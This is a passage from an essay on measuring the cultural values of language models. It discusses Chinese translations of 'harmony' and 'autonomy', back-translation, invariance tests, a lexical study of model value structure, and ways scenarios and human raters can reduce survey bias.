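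Heine and colleagues also mention a different explanation for such results, that people value what they lack. This explanation seems even harder to apply to a model.

### Translating "harmony" and "autonomy"

Neither word has a single Chinese equivalent. These are some of the usual renderings:

| English | Chinese | What it often brings to mind | Likely translation back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | *hexie* (和谐) | Social order and official slogans, but also families | Harmony |
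| Harmony | *hemu* (和睦) | Relatives or neighbours who get along | Harmony |
| Autonomy | *zizhu* (自主) | Deciding for oneself, or national self-reliance | Autonomy, independence |
| Autonomy | *zizhi* (自治) | Regional self-government | Autonomy |
| Autonomy | *zilü* (自律) | Self-discipline | Self-discipline |

The official list of core socialist values uses *hexie* for harmony. The Chinese leadership made "harmonious society" a slogan in the 2000s, and internet users responded by joking that censors had "harmonised" deleted posts. A question about *hexie* may therefore bring up politics, while one about *hemu*, another word for harmony, may bring up family life. *Zizhu* (autonomy) also has official uses, but they concern the independence of the country and its technology rather than personal decisions such as a daughter's choice of career.

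In the formula, a word that official texts always present as good could have a high intercept and a low loading, so almost every respondent would endorse it, however they treat their own parents. A model trained on many such texts might also rate *hexie* highly, whatever advice it gives families.

Researchers usually check translations by *back-translation*. One translator puts the items into Chinese, another puts them back into English without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This would catch the problem with *zilü*, which comes back as "self-discipline", although Chinese philosophers also use it for Kant's idea of moral autonomy. It would miss the problem with *zizhi*, which comes back as "autonomy" even though a Chinese reader is likely to think of Tibet or Inner Mongolia, and it would miss the difference between *hexie* and *hemu*. Heine and colleagues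 list back-translation among the methods that can correct many of the problems in cross-cultural surveys, but that seems optimistic for "autonomy" and "harmony".

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which translated versions of the same item changed models' scores by 5% to 20%. Auditors could check for this effect by commissioning two independent Chinese translations of a value questionnaire. If a model's answers to the two Chinese versions differ as much as its answers in Chinese and English do, auditors can't attribute the difference between languages to culture.

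Comparing respondents who share a language avoids the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* describes research within China, where people in rice-growing areas show more signs of collectivism than those in wheat-growing areas. Rice farmers had to coordinate irrigation and needed about twice as much labour per hectare as wheat farmers. Both areas have the same national government, and the researchers didn't need to translate from English for one group but not the other.

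The equivalent for models is to ask Chinese and American models the same questions in Chinese. A poor translation may still make the questions measure the wrong thing, but it can't by itself create a difference between two groups of models given the same wording. When a study compares one model across two languages, a poor translation can create a difference, so some of the language effects in earlier studies may be translation effects.

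### Do human value structures fit models at all?

So far, direct tests of invariance in models mostly concern personality, and the results are poor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with opposite statements, by up to 1.5 scale points. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits the questionnaire measures in people, so they failed the first step of invariance, which is having the same structure.

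*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) points to a similar problem on a larger scale. Fifty models answered 45 questionnaires designed to measure different human characteristics, and a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between the models. Response style and the general manner that developers train into assistants might each explain part of this.

For values, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to find the structure in the models' own writing instead of assuming Schwartz's. Their method works as follows:

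1. One model breaks a large collection of model-written text into short statements that express a value, such as a preference for creative work over highly structured work.
2. Another model names the values behind each statement. Autonomy was among the most frequent, with 14,971 appearances.
3. The researchers remove near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent name.
4. They measure these values in the free-text answers of 33 models, each under 21 different instructions that steer it towards certain values. This gives 693 "respondents".
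5. A principal component analysis finds which values rise and fall together.

The five resulting factors were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. None is autonomy or harmony, and none corresponds to a scale from individualism to collectivism. Ye and colleagues report that their system describes models' values better than Schwartz's and predicts more accurately how safely the models behave.

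The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because the researchers derived and tested it on the same kind of data. The 693 respondents are also far from independent, and the 21 instructions may have shaped the structure. The five factors may describe how models act when told to hold a value more than how they differ without such instructions.

Even if the five factors are right, auditors can still ask whether a model advises the woman to go or to stay, because that comparison doesn't require autonomy to be a factor. But the result weakens the case for using that choice to give the model a general label such as "collectivist". Psychologists at least have theories about why a person's attitudes to parents, employers and neighbours might go together, whereas a model's attitudes may have no connection beyond what its developer's training happened to produce.

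A proper invariance test for autonomy and harmony would need many independent models from each country, because it is nearly impossible to estimate factor loadings from ten Chinese models.

### What choices, scenarios and human raters can fix

Forced choice keeps a model from agreeing with everything, since it can't pick both options. Meyer and colleagues warn that a model can still favor an option because of its label or position, so auditors still need to swap the options. Forced choice also doesn't fix translation problems, so if *hexie* sounds like a slogan, it will still sound like one when the model has to choose between it and another word.

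Concrete scenarios can avoid naming the values. The question about the job doesn't have to mention harmony, and "your parents want you close by" is easier to translate than "harmony". Scenarios may also reduce the reference group effect. Heine and colleagues cite research on Chinese and American respondents in which answers to concrete scenarios matched cultural experts' predictions, but ratings of the same values didn't. This is encouraging, though less so if the experts also confused warmth with duty.

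Even a well-translated scenario can pose a different problem in each country. China's constitution gives adult children a duty to support their parents, and many elderly people in the countryside have only a small pension. A model that advises the woman to stay might give family duty a higher priority, or its advice might reflect an assumption that her parents would struggle without her. The auditor should specify the parents' circumstances in the scenario, for example that they are healthy and have enough money, and keep these details the same in both languages.

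Native speakers can find problems that neither format removes. Before the audit, they could rate how strongly each option expresses autonomy or duty, and the auditor could drop options whose ratings differ between the two languages. Afterwards, they could check the scores judge models give the advice.

But human raters have reference groups too. A rater in Chengdu and a rater in Chicago may each call a reply "balanced" because it sounds like the advice people normally give where they live. To detect this, the auditor can have both groups rate the same few fixed replies, carefully translated, along with the models' replies. If the Chinese raters rate the fixed replies 2.6 on average for individualism and the American raters rate them 2.1, about half a point of any difference in the other ratings probably comes from the raters or the translation rather than the models.
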